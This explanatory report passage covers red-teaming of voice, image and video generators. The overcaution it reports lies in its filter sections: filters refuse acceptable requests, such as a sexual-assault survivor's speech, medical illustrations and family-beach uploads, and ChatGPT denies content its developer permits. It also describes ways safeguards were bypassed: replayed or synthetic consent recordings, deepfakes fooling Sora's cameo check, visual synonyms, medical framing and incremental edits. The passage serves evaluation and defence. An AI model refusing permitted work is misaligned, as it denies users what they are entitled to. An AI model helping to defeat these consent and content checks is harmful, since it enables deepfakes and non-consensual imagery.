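OpenAI lists several limits of the method, including that the text-to-speech program may misread the prompt, so the model answers a different question from the one on the test. Equations, code and text that relies on its layout are especially unsuitable. When Saygili and colleagues gave their Turkish model 96 sentences containing digits, none kept all its important details, such as amounts and dates, through synthesis and transcription. When a program first wrote the numbers out as words, 86 of the sentences did. Another model handled raw digits much better,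 so testers need to check the particular program they are using.

Synthetic prompts may also differ from the way people talk. OpenAI mentions differences in intonation, emotion, background noise and people speaking at the same time. Testers can add some of these artificially. Saygili and colleagues passed more than a fifth of their training clips through a simulation of a room, a microphone, noise and a phone-like channel, and the same technique would make test prompts more realistic. A user who hesitates, gets angry or interrupts at an awkward moment is harder to imitate, which is still a good reason to use human testers.

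The last limit on OpenAI's list also affects its live checks, because a transcript leaves out changes of voice, sound effects and background noises.

### Approved voices that resemble someone

GPT-4o's voice check assumes that the preset voices are acceptable. In May 2024, the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, objected that one of them, Sky, sounded "eerily similar" to her (Grantham-Philips, 2024).

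OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's account. OpenAI issued a casting call in May 2023, received more than 400 submissions and recorded five actors that summer. In September 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson to become a sixth voice. She declined, and he tried again three days before OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. On the day of the launch, Altman posted the single word "her". OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, but maintained that the voice belonged to a different actress and that it had never meant to imitate Johansson.

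Records seen by the Washington Post support part of this account. According to the Post's report, carried by The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the hired actress's natural voice sounds identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

The American broadcaster NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. About a dozen would still have been at least as close, and several of the models the researchers used often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. The researchers concluded that Johansson's voice and Sky were "similar but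 likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reports that another expert found no match between the two voices.

These results are compatible, because a program can rate two voices as unusually similar and still classify them as belonging to different people. It cannot determine whether OpenAI chose the voice because of the resemblance, or how much resemblance is too much. GPT-4o's check would not have flagged Sky, because the output matched the preset Sky voice. Red-teamers might have noticed the resemblance if asked to assess the preset voices. A developer could also compare each candidate with a large collection of famous voices before launch, but Kato's results suggest that many actors would resemble someone in it by chance.

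A similar dispute over Google's NotebookLM, which turns uploaded documents into an AI-narrated podcast, has reached the courts. In a complaint filed in January 2026, *Greene v. Google* (2026), the former NPR host David Greene alleges that the product copies his voice and manner of delivery. His evidence includes an analysis by a forensic software company, which gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had trained NotebookLM on his voice. PC Gamer notes that the scale runs from −100% to 100%, so 53% does not mean that the odds are about even. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the forensic company considers the rating relatively high, but the complaint does not prove Greene's claim.

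In 2026 a federal court sent Greene's case against Google back to a California state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that Greene's claims allege that the product's output imitates his voice, and that copyright law does not cover a voice. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a California judge rejected Google's request to dismiss the claims. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Google copied Greene's voice.

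### Independent tests of voice-cloning products

Voice-cloning products are meant to produce convincing copies, so testers check whether the product makes sure that the person whose voice is cloned has agreed. Outsiders have been able to test this without an invitation from the developer because anyone can sign up.

For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), Consumer Reports tried to clone a voice with each of six products, using existing audio of an employee, according to IT Brew (2025). Four products required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording but accepted a replayed one. Descript required the speaker to record a consent statement, which NBC Miami describes as difficult to fake except with another cloning service.

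The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) describes an earlier test of six products, four of which Consumer Reports later examined. The campaign group tried to make each product read five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, for 40 attempts per product. It counted an attempt as a safety failure if the result was convincing and recognisable.

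| Product | Consent check in the 2025 test | Weakness in the 2025 test | Convincing clones in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's declaration | No technical check | 14 of 40 |
| Speechify | User's declaration | No technical check | 40 of 40 |
| PlayHT | User's declaration | No technical check | 40 of 40 |
| Lovo | User's declaration | No technical check | Not tested |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Synthetic speech | 34 of 40 |
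| Resemble AI | Live recording | Replayed audio | Not tested |
| Invideo AI | Not tested | Not tested | 38 of 40 |
| Veed | Not tested | Not tested | 27 of 40 |

The 2024 researchers obtained convincing clones in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. Safeguards blocked only 25 of the other 47 attempts, all of them on ElevenLabs. In the remaining 22, the product made an unconvincing recording, and a better model would have made a convincing one.

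Those 25 blocks covered all five statements for each of the five American and British politicians in the test. ElevenLabs blocked none of the statements for the three European Union politicians, which suggests that its safeguard used a list of protected people. Such a list can work well for the people on it but doesn't protect anyone else, and an ordinary employee is unlikely to be on one. This limit would explain how the best product in the 2024 test could be among the four that Consumer Reports criticised a year later. ElevenLabs told Newsday after the 2024 test that it was constantly improving its safeguards.

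Both tests have limits. The 2024 researchers judged for themselves whether a clone was convincing, and a speaker-comparison score would have made their results easier to repeat. Consumer Reports tested few products, and not every company answered its questions, as Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out. Consumer Reports faulted four of the six products for failing to take basic steps, while NBC Miami counts five with safeguards that are easy to bypass, because it includes Resemble AI. A small test is still enough to show whether a product checks consent at all, because a single clone that goes through after someone ticks a box shows that the box does not verify anything.

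The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a more recent test of Speechify alone. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It makes legal allegations and does not give the number of attempts, so it is weaker evidence than a count of successes and failures.

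The students cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure. Speechify now prompted users to read a script aloud, but it accepted a recording that did not match the script, and users could avoid the step by uploading a file. Users still declared consent by ticking a box. The students then entered the texts of well-known frauds, including a fake tax demand and a call from a grandchild in jail, and Speechify read them all aloud. They also used a speech by Joe Biden to recreate the message of a 2024 robocall that had told people not to vote.

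The script could have been a useful safeguard if Speechify had checked that the words matched and that the reader sounded like the person in the uploaded sample. A fraudster would then have needed more than an old recording. But good synthetic speech might pass both checks. In the 2024 test, three products required a specific spoken statement, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers produced it with another company's cloning tool. Unless a company's consent check can also detect synthetic speech, it can therefore be only as strong as its competitors' checks.

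## Testing for imitation of real people in images and video

A voice-cloning product needs a recording of the person it imitates. An image or video generator can imitate anyone from a photograph, and it may not need one for famous people because it has learned from many pictures of them. Testers therefore try several ways of getting a generator to depict a real person.

The simplest test is to ask for a public figure by name, which tests the filters that check the request. Testers also describe the person without the name, for example by job, appearance or best-known role. They upload photographs with no text that identifies anyone, to see whether the system detects that a real person is in the picture. They also edit existing pictures and clips, since one change can make a harmless original harmful, such as adding an envelope of cash to a minister's hand in a news photograph of a handshake.

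Testers need separate tests for imitation of private individuals. A generator usually can't depict a private individual from a name alone, so the danger comes from someone uploading a photograph of that person. Testers should use photographs of themselves or volunteers for this, not of strangers. They also need a different way to judge the results than they use for celebrities, because only people who know a private individual can tell whether an output shows that person.

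### Why blocking names was not enough

Before releasing DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI let a small number of users try an early version through ChatGPT and Discord. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 of their requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures, which it put at less than 2.6% of the total. Occasionally the user had not named the person. Red-teamers found that they could also produce such images deliberately by hinting at who they meant.

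A blocklist checks requests for forbidden names, so it can't catch a request that describes a person without naming them. If most of the training pictures that match the description show the same person, the model is likely to draw that person anyway. Removing names from requests does not fully solve the problem either, because the rest of the description remains. In one of OpenAI's test prompts, which asked for Nelson Mandela in a superhero's suit, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a well-respected elderly black politician", which still suggests Mandela.

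OpenAI responded with refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist and an output classifier. The classifier could remove a famous face even if nothing in the request suggested one.

OpenAI then tested the safeguards on two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set, which asked for public figures outright. With the early version, 2.5% of the resulting images contained a public figure, and with the release version none did. The second set consisted of real users' requests from the trial that were likely to produce public figures but often asked for them less directly. About 0.7% of these still produced one, and a test using only explicit requests would have missed these failures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the second set, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the rest led to images without public figures. OpenAI did not report how many of the refusals were justified.

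OpenAI counted the public figures by using one program to find faces and GPT-4 to identify them, and people reviewed the labels. A count of zero therefore means that this process recognised no one. It could have missed a regional politician whom neither GPT-4 nor the reviewers knew.

### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI designed DALL·E 3 to block images of all public figures. It has since loosened and tightened its rules, and each change has altered what testers look for.

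| Product | Public figures | Other real people |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Blocked | Only some users could upload pictures or videos of people |
| GPT-4o's image generator, March 2025 | Adults allowed, unless they opted out | Users could edit photographs of adults but not of children |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Blocked, unless they opted in | Blocked, unless they opted in |
| Sora 2, March 2026 | Blocked, unless they opted in | Users could upload photographs if they declared that the people in them had agreed |

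For the first Sora, testers uploaded many kinds of pictures and videos, including some of public figures. OpenAI reports that this revealed gaps in the checks on both uploads and outputs, and that Sora could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI strengthened the filters and decided to let only some users upload pictures and videos of people at first, under close monitoring, although artists had told the company they valued the feature.

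One of Sora's filters looked for prompts that would show someone in a harmful or misleading way. Testing such a filter requires pairs of requests that use the same photograph. For example, one might show a man giving a toast at a wedding, and the other might show him collapsing drunk there. If the filter blocks both, it may only be detecting that the photograph shows a person. OpenAI did not publish a score for this filter. For a related filter, which looked for deceptive election content, OpenAI reported 98% recall and 89% precision on about 500 synthetic prompts. Sora also checked one frame per second of the finished video for such content, so testers need to try events that last less than a second.

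For its 2025 image generator, OpenAI stopped counting a recognisable picture of an adult public figure as a failure, because it wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It still aimed to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors, and erotic or otherwise prohibited pictures of anyone. Testers therefore have to judge what the person in the picture is doing, which is harder than recognising a face. OpenAI acknowledges that only the target would recognise some kinds of harassment. For example, a picture of a woman next to a huge birthday cake looks friendly to anyone who doesn't know that the sender has spent months mocking her weight. A classifier can't detect that history from the image, so OpenAI also asks people to report abuse.

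The opt-out raises the same problem OpenAI had with DALL·E 3, so testers should test it with the names, descriptions and uploaded photographs of people who have opted out. They should also check that the safeguard doesn't block everyone who shares a name with someone who has opted out.

Sora 2 users recorded a cameo by letting the app scan their face and check that a live person was in front of the camera. They could then let friends put them in videos. Testers now had to find out whether the app would accept an impostor and whether it would still generate videos of real people who had no cameo.

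They also had to test the limits people set on their permission. OpenAI says people could withdraw permission at any time, see every video that included them, including other users' drafts, and turn on stricter rules against embarrassing situations. A tester with two accounts can check these promises, for example by withdrawing permission from one account while the other has an unfinished video.

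### Impostors and the consent check

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, attacked Sora 2's consent check within a day of the launch. Its chief executive, Colman, writes in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that the company imitated business leaders and entertainers using public footage of them. Sora required movements, spoken words and a statement that the user was not impersonating anyone, and it accepted every imitation. An impostor could therefore make the app treat someone else as having consented.

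OpenAI and Reality Defender disagreed about how much skill the attack took. The TIME article *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes Colman's claim that "any smart 10th grader" could work out which tools to use. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute that the attack had worked, but said that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse.

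Reality Defender has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' checks fail, and it did not say how many people it imitated. It reports that its own product flagged all the fakes with more than 95% confidence. Without knowing how often that product flags real people, we can't tell whether OpenAI could have used it without turning away many honest users. But even a few successful imitations show that people could not rely on OpenAI's check to protect their likeness.

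One alternative is to make users prove their identity with verified documents. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, favours this because it would make abusers easier to trace, but he acknowledges that users would lose their anonymity. Testers would then have to try fake and stolen documents as well as fake faces.

### Dead public figures and other complaints

Because dead people cannot record a cameo, the feature did not settle who could give permission to depict them. On 17 October 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. acknowledged in a joint statement that some users had made "disrespectful depictions" of King. OpenAI said it was strengthening its guardrails for historical figures, according to the statement, which McCarty quotes in an article for the website Movieguide.

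OpenAI had said that Sora 2 would not depict public figures from a text prompt, but it had not mentioned the dead. Testers who tried only living celebrities could have concluded that the safeguard worked and missed the videos of King. Testers also could not say what counted as a failure until OpenAI decided what it would allow. A video of King giving one of his speeches might be a school project, but the same scene with invented words might be mockery or propaganda.

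US law gives developers no single rule to follow. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, notes that most states have some form of right of publicity, which protects people against misuse of their likeness, but that some have none.

Living people's likenesses also caused disputes. Aviatrix, a security company, lists news reports that OpenAI strengthened Sora's protections in October 2025 after concerns about celebrity deepfakes, and that the campaign group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to scrap the app. Protecting likenesses would not prevent every deceptive video, because a false news clip does not need to show anyone famous. The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* describes an investigation in which convincing fake footage was easy to produce.

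### Uploads on the user's word

In March 2026, OpenAI described a new rule that let Sora users make videos from photographs of their family and friends if they declared that the people pictured had agreed. This declaration was no better a check on consent than the tick boxes on voice-cloning products. Testers therefore have to assume that the user is lying and find out what the product will do with the photograph.

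OpenAI said that it put stricter limits on videos made from uploaded photographs of people than on those that used "characters", its new name for cameos, and stricter limits still on pictures of children. A declaration of consent is weaker evidence than a live recording, so the stricter limits make sense. To test the difference, a volunteer could record a character and provide an ordinary photograph. Testers would then send the same requests with each and look for any that worked only with the photograph. They could also upload photographs of celebrities, since OpenAI still aimed to block public figures who had not created a character.

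One day after OpenAI published these rules, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company planned to close Sora and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and the API was due to close on 24 September.

The model may return in another form. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's October report *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, says that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that wanted to turn Sora into a tool for professional filmmakers. Its founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If it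 did, the model would need new tests, because much of the protection for real people came from OpenAI's filters and consent feature, which the start-up might not get.

### Image models in 2026

Recent image models are better at keeping a face the same when they edit a photograph. *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy*, an article about GPT Image 1.5, points out that this helps both honest editing and misuse. Filters usually blocked sexual or violent results, but users could still make embarrassing pictures of people without their consent. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that its September model was even better at preserving the people and objects in uploaded photographs. Testers can't rely on old results, because an edit that turned a volunteer into a vague lookalike on one model may produce a convincing fake on the next.

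OpenAI warned in its *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, and it repeated the warning for Images 2.5. Its published results do not show how well it controls these deepfakes, because the results for Images 2.5 group depictions of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts in an "other" category. In this category, 1.64% of adversarial prompts to Sunburst and 1.53% of those to Flare, the two Images 2.5 models, led to a violating image that the safeguards missed. The figure for Images 2.0 was 2.08%.

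These percentages would fit a set of about 914 prompts, with 15 failures for Sunburst, 14 for Flare and 19 for Images 2.0. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI found none statistically significant. Most of the failures could have involved real people, or none of them.

Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can also make animated GIFs. Testers need to check whether it will animate a photograph of a real person and, if so, what it will show that person doing. A man with his arm raised in a photograph may appear to be waving, but an animation could show him hitting the person next to him.

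## Testing for sexual content involving adults

A picture of a woman in a bikini is a good response to a request for a swimwear advertisement, but a failure if the user asked for a portrait of an accountant. It is a much more serious failure if the user uploaded a photograph of a colleague in office clothes, because the product has undressed a real person without her consent. Testers therefore need to look for four separate problems, each with its own prompts and definition of failure.

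| Problem | What testers try | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for sexual content and gets it | Direct requests, and indirect ones that avoid obvious words | Anything more explicit than the product's rules allow |
| An innocent request produces sexual content | Ordinary requests for pictures of people | Any sexualised result, even one that the rules would allow on request |
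| The model speaks erotically | Spoken conversations that vary the words and the tone of voice | Erotic words, or ordinary words in an erotic delivery |
| The product makes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Requests to sexualise photographs of volunteers or computer-generated people | Any sexual or nude picture that shows a recognisable person who has not agreed to it |

A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about another. A list of blocked words can stop many direct requests for pornography, but it can't stop a model from producing sexual content in response to an innocent request, because the request contains none of those words. A program that detects nudity could miss a picture of a fully clothed colleague in a sexual pose.

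### How testers got past the safeguards

Visual synonyms are innocent words that can produce a forbidden picture. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers used them to get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image model, and that OpenAI reinforced those defences before release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) also describes improvements to the text filters during the model's early trial. Testers still found the same weakness in early versions of DALL·E 3 in 2023.

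The problem came back because a developer can block a synonym only after noticing how people use it, and an image model has learned far more words than anyone could list. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI therefore added a classifier that checked the finished image, whatever the wording of the request.

Another tactic is to give the nudity an apparent reason. Early users of DALL·E 3 sometimes got pictures of nudity in a medical setting, and OpenAI used these as examples to improve the system. A year later, Sora's red-teamers found that medical, science fiction and fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against erotic videos until OpenAI added more. OpenAI doesn't say which safeguard failed, but the check on the prompt seems most likely, since the tactic depends on how the request describes the scene.

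Erotic requests presented as medical ones are hard to filter because many medical requests are genuine. A nurse may want an illustration of how to check a breast for lumps, and a filter that blocks every mention of breasts would refuse it. After developers fix the filter, testers should try both genuine medical requests and disguised erotic ones to check that it blocks only the erotic ones.

Sora's testers also tried suggestive wording and metaphors. Over many attempts, they learned which kinds of wording triggered refusals. A test that allows only one attempt per idea would therefore underestimate what a persistent user can achieve.

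Sora's editing tools let testers turn an allowed clip into a forbidden one step by step. This exposed weaknesses in both the checks that consider each request separately and the output classifier. Each step may look like a small change to an acceptable clip, but the classifier should have caught the final video regardless of how testers made it. OpenAI used the red-teamers' findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

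Testers also turned harmless uploads into erotic videos. OpenAI made its classifiers stricter for uploaded images than for text prompts, and stricter still for uploads that included people. As a result, an honest user editing a clip of a family beach holiday is now more likely to be refused than one who types a description of a beach.

### How OpenAI trained DALL·E 3's image check

OpenAI's output classifier for DALL·E 3 had two parts. The first was CLIP, an existing neural network trained to match pictures with captions, which turned each picture into a list of numbers. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained a small second model to turn those numbers into a score for how "racy" the picture was. OpenAI uses "racy" for content that could include nudity or sexual material.

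The main difficulty was getting correctly labelled training images. At first, OpenAI ran its text classifier on the prompts and gave each image the same label as its prompt. But a prompt that looks unsafe can produce a safe image, so the training set contained safe images labelled as racy, and the image classifier learned these errors.

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft program that estimates how likely a picture is to be racy. The program's yes-or-no labels were too unreliable for OpenAI's purposes, but its scores were useful. OpenAI ranked the pictures by score and had people check a sample of 1,024. It used their answers to choose a better threshold, then relabelled the training set with it.

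OpenAI used a different method for pictures in which only a small area was offensive. It took 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless pictures, and replaced a patch covering a fifth of each harmless picture with a racy one. A classifier trained on these alone might have learned to flag any pasted patch, so OpenAI also made copies of the harmless pictures with another harmless picture pasted in the same place.

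The classifier had been scoring only a square from the middle of each new picture, which left out the ends of wide or tall ones. OpenAI's last change was to have it score three overlapping squares and keep the highest score.

The table gives the results after each change. The false alarms come from a separate test set, which OpenAI calls eval1.

| Version of the classifier | Racy pictures caught in early users' data | False alarms on eval1 | Hard pictures caught, out of 64 |
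|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 22.3% | 1 |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 16.9% | 7 |
| Cleaned labels | 89.8% | 9.6% | 24 |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 10.6% | 31 |
| Pasted patches | 92.5% | 10.4% | 41 |
| Three squares | 93.9% | 10.4% | 50 |

Cleaning the labels helped most. It accounted for 24 of the 49 additional hard pictures that the final version caught, and it also cut false alarms. Checking three squares added nine hard pictures as the last step but only one when OpenAI tried it on the original classifier, because checking more places helps little if the classifier can't recognise what is there.

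Using three squares did not change the false alarms on eval1. This is surprising, because keeping the highest of three scores should produce at least a few more. One explanation may be that eval1 consisted of square pictures, for which all three squares would be the same. If so, the test could not measure how many extra false alarms the change would cause on wide and tall pictures.

OpenAI also measured how reliably each version gave racy pictures higher scores than harmless ones. On this measure, random guessing gets 50 and a perfect classifier gets 100. The improvements raised the score from 98.4 to 98.8 on a red-team dataset, and from 63.7 to 85.1 on pictures from early users. If OpenAI had used only the red-team pictures, it might have concluded that the original classifier needed little improvement. Testers who are trying to produce pornography may get pictures that are easy to classify,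 while ordinary use may produce more that are hard to classify.

In these 2023 results, the final classifier still missed 14 of the 64 hard pictures. OpenAI had also used those 64 pictures to compare versions during development, so the classifier may have done worse on other hard pictures. For its 2025 image generator, OpenAI checked finished pictures with a model that reasons about the company's content rules.

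### Sexual pictures that nobody asked for

An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally made suggestive pictures in response to ordinary requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic. OpenAI saw this with both men and women, but it was especially noticeable with women. Testers can look for this difference by requesting the same scene with a man and with a woman. They should also repeat each request many times, since the problem appears only occasionally.

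Training data is one possible source of the problem, but filtering it has side effects. Women appeared in a disproportionate share of the pictures that OpenAI's filters removed as sexual, so strict filtering made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and used narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. This added more pictures of women to the training data, but it may also have let in more mildly suggestive ones, which would make later checks more important.

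Refusing the request would be a poor solution when the user has done nothing wrong, so OpenAI had DALL·E 3 try again. If the output classifier labeled a picture racy, the system sent the same prompt back to the image model with a special flag. DALL·E 3 makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. The flag made the classifier influence those steps, steering the picture away from whatever might have led to that label. The user could then get an acceptable picture of a picnic instead of an error message.

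OpenAI tested the release version on innocent prompts that were likely to lead to suggestive pictures. It had GPT-4 write examples because real users' data contained few. The share that produced racy or borderline pictures dropped to 0.7%. OpenAI did not publish the earlier share, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The result is also less convincing if OpenAI counted the failures with the same classifier that had steered the pictures. The steering could then have led to pictures that the classifier passed but a person would still call suggestive.

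### Sora's accuracy figures

For Sora, OpenAI tested how well the safeguards caught nudity and suggestive content. It used this formula, first for the checks on the request and then for the system as a whole:

accuracy = (N − missed) / N

N is the number of violating samples, and "missed" is the number that got through. In 2024, Sora's accuracy was 97.25% for the input checks and 97.59% end to end.

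This accuracy measure is called recall in other tests. It counts only samples that break the rules, so a filter that blocked every request would score 100%. The figures therefore do not show how often Sora refused acceptable scenes, such as a mother breastfeeding in a family drama.

The two figures are also very close. OpenAI says it used about 200 samples per category, but the percentages best fit 291 samples, with eight getting past the input checks and seven of those also getting past the output checks. If so, checking the finished video stopped only one of the eight. Eight cases are too few to judge the output classifier, but they give little reason to think it would catch what the input checks miss.

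The samples could come from early users, red-teamers and GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish the mix, which matters because a direct request written by GPT-4 is probably easier to catch than one a red-teamer has spent hours refining. The company changed its thresholds after seeing the results, so the released product may have been stricter than the version it tested.

### Erotic speech

OpenAI said it restricted erotic speech in GPT-4o by running its text classifier on a transcript of the user's words and blocking the reply if the classifier detected erotic or violent content. A separate check covered transcripts of both the user's and the model's words, but it blocked only certain high-severity categories.

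If a user asks the model to read a weather forecast in a seductive whisper, the forecast itself will look harmless in a transcript, which may omit any sighs and gasps. A conversation can also become erotic gradually without the user saying anything explicit, so a check on the user's words might miss it.

The check can also block people who are not asking for anything erotic. OpenAI describes the trigger both as erotic or violent "language" in the user's speech and as a "request" for such content. Someone who wants to talk about having been sexually assaulted may use explicit language without requesting erotic content, and a filter that reacts to the language alone would cut off the reply.

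Testers can keep the words the same and change the tone they ask for. They can also discuss sexual health, crime reports and novels to see what the filter blocks by mistake. People need to listen to the replies, because a grader that reads transcripts will miss the same things as the safeguard. OpenAI did not publish a separate score for erotic speech.

### Intimate images of real people

Testers looking for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) could cause the harm they are trying to prevent. A tester who uses the product to undress a stranger in a photograph has made a non-consensual intimate image, even if nobody outside the company sees it. Computer-generated faces avoid this problem, and Sora's red-teamers used AI-generated media as well as publicly available images. However, testers can't use a generated face to check whether the product would recognise and protect a public figure.

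Using volunteers makes the test more realistic, but they need to understand what they are agreeing to. Someone might accept the idea of the test and still be upset by the resulting picture. A developer can reduce the harm by having a program grade the results and by deleting them afterwards, so that few or no people have to see them.

The threshold for failure should be lower for real adults than for imaginary ones, because a picture can humiliate someone without showing nudity. For Sora 2, OpenAI used additional classifiers on videos of real people that aimed to stop "racy output" as well as nudity, and it scored adult sexual content separately with and without a real person's likeness. Separate scores are useful because good results on imaginary adults could offset poor protection for real people in a single average.

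OpenAI did not score sexual pictures of real people separately for Images 2.5. Roughly one in 200 adversarial sexual prompts got past Sunburst's safeguards, and one in 100 got past Flare's, so these prompts could have produced pictures of real or imaginary people. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes that people have already used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children.

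### Where to draw the line

Testers can't define a failure until the developer decides what sexual content adults may make, and OpenAI has changed its mind about this several times. In 2024, it published the first version of the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Brown (2024) reported in the magazine Reason that under this version, models should not produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica. OpenAI also said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content.

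After working with artists on Sora, OpenAI concluded that a storytelling tool needed to be more flexible about some sensitive subjects than a general product like ChatGPT. For example, a film about an affair may need a bedroom scene. OpenAI limited Sora to adults but still banned explicit sexual content.

In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the new version: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Models could still decline requests for other sexual content. According to Fortune (2025), the new rules allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. OpenAI still aimed to block all erotic pictures in the image generator it released a month later, with stronger safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

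Even under a clear ban, stricter blocking can lead to more refusals of acceptable requests. OpenAI reports that, in tests based on red-teamers' conversations about erotic content, adding the chat model's refusals to the 2025 image generator's other safeguards reduced unsafe results from 2.9% to 2.1% but raised the share of acceptable requests refused from 8.8% to 11.6%. These refusals are the policy's main effect on people who paint nudes or write about sex education.

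In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to let verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" but that the planned mode covered only text. Explicit pictures would have stayed banned, but a user could still have asked for a sexual story about a named colleague who hadn't consented.

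Some users found the existing rules confusing. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's user forum, includes a complaint that ChatGPT itself had denied that it would ever allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its developer's plans, but the complaint shows why testers should check whether a model refuses permitted content as well as whether it produces forbidden content. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post, welcomed the idea of allowing erotica but argued that models without limits make it easy for users to overstep their own boundaries and get hurt.

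The plan also met opposition inside and outside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice before shelving it in March 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026), employees and investors worried about how sexualised AI content would affect society. Critics also feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that minors would see sexual material. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding.

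Red-teaming could answer only some of these objections. Testers can find out whether a teenager can get past an age check or whether the model will write about a real person, but a few weeks of testing can't show whether a year of erotic conversations makes someone lonelier. That requires a study that follows users over time.

The adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force. If OpenAI revives the text-only plan, testers will need to check that ChatGPT's permission to write erotica does not extend to other parts of the product. A user might, for example, ask ChatGPT to illustrate an erotic story it has just written or to read it aloud.

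## Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material within the law

Testers can check safeguards against adult content by trying to make a model produce a forbidden picture and counting how often they succeed. If they succeeded in producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they would be committing a crime in many countries, even if they worked for the developer and deleted the picture at once. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as someone creates it, while other synthetic media does harm only when someone shares it. Developers therefore have to test their safeguards without producing CSAM.

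### What British and American law forbid

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks, states in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that creating or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in the UK in all contexts, including when the child is entirely invented. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains which laws apply. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs", meaning any image, however made, that "appears to be a photograph". The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers other "prohibited images" of children, such as drawings, so testers can't avoid the law by asking a model for a cartoon.

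The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers. But such an image would still be illegal if an ordinary image model produced it during a test.

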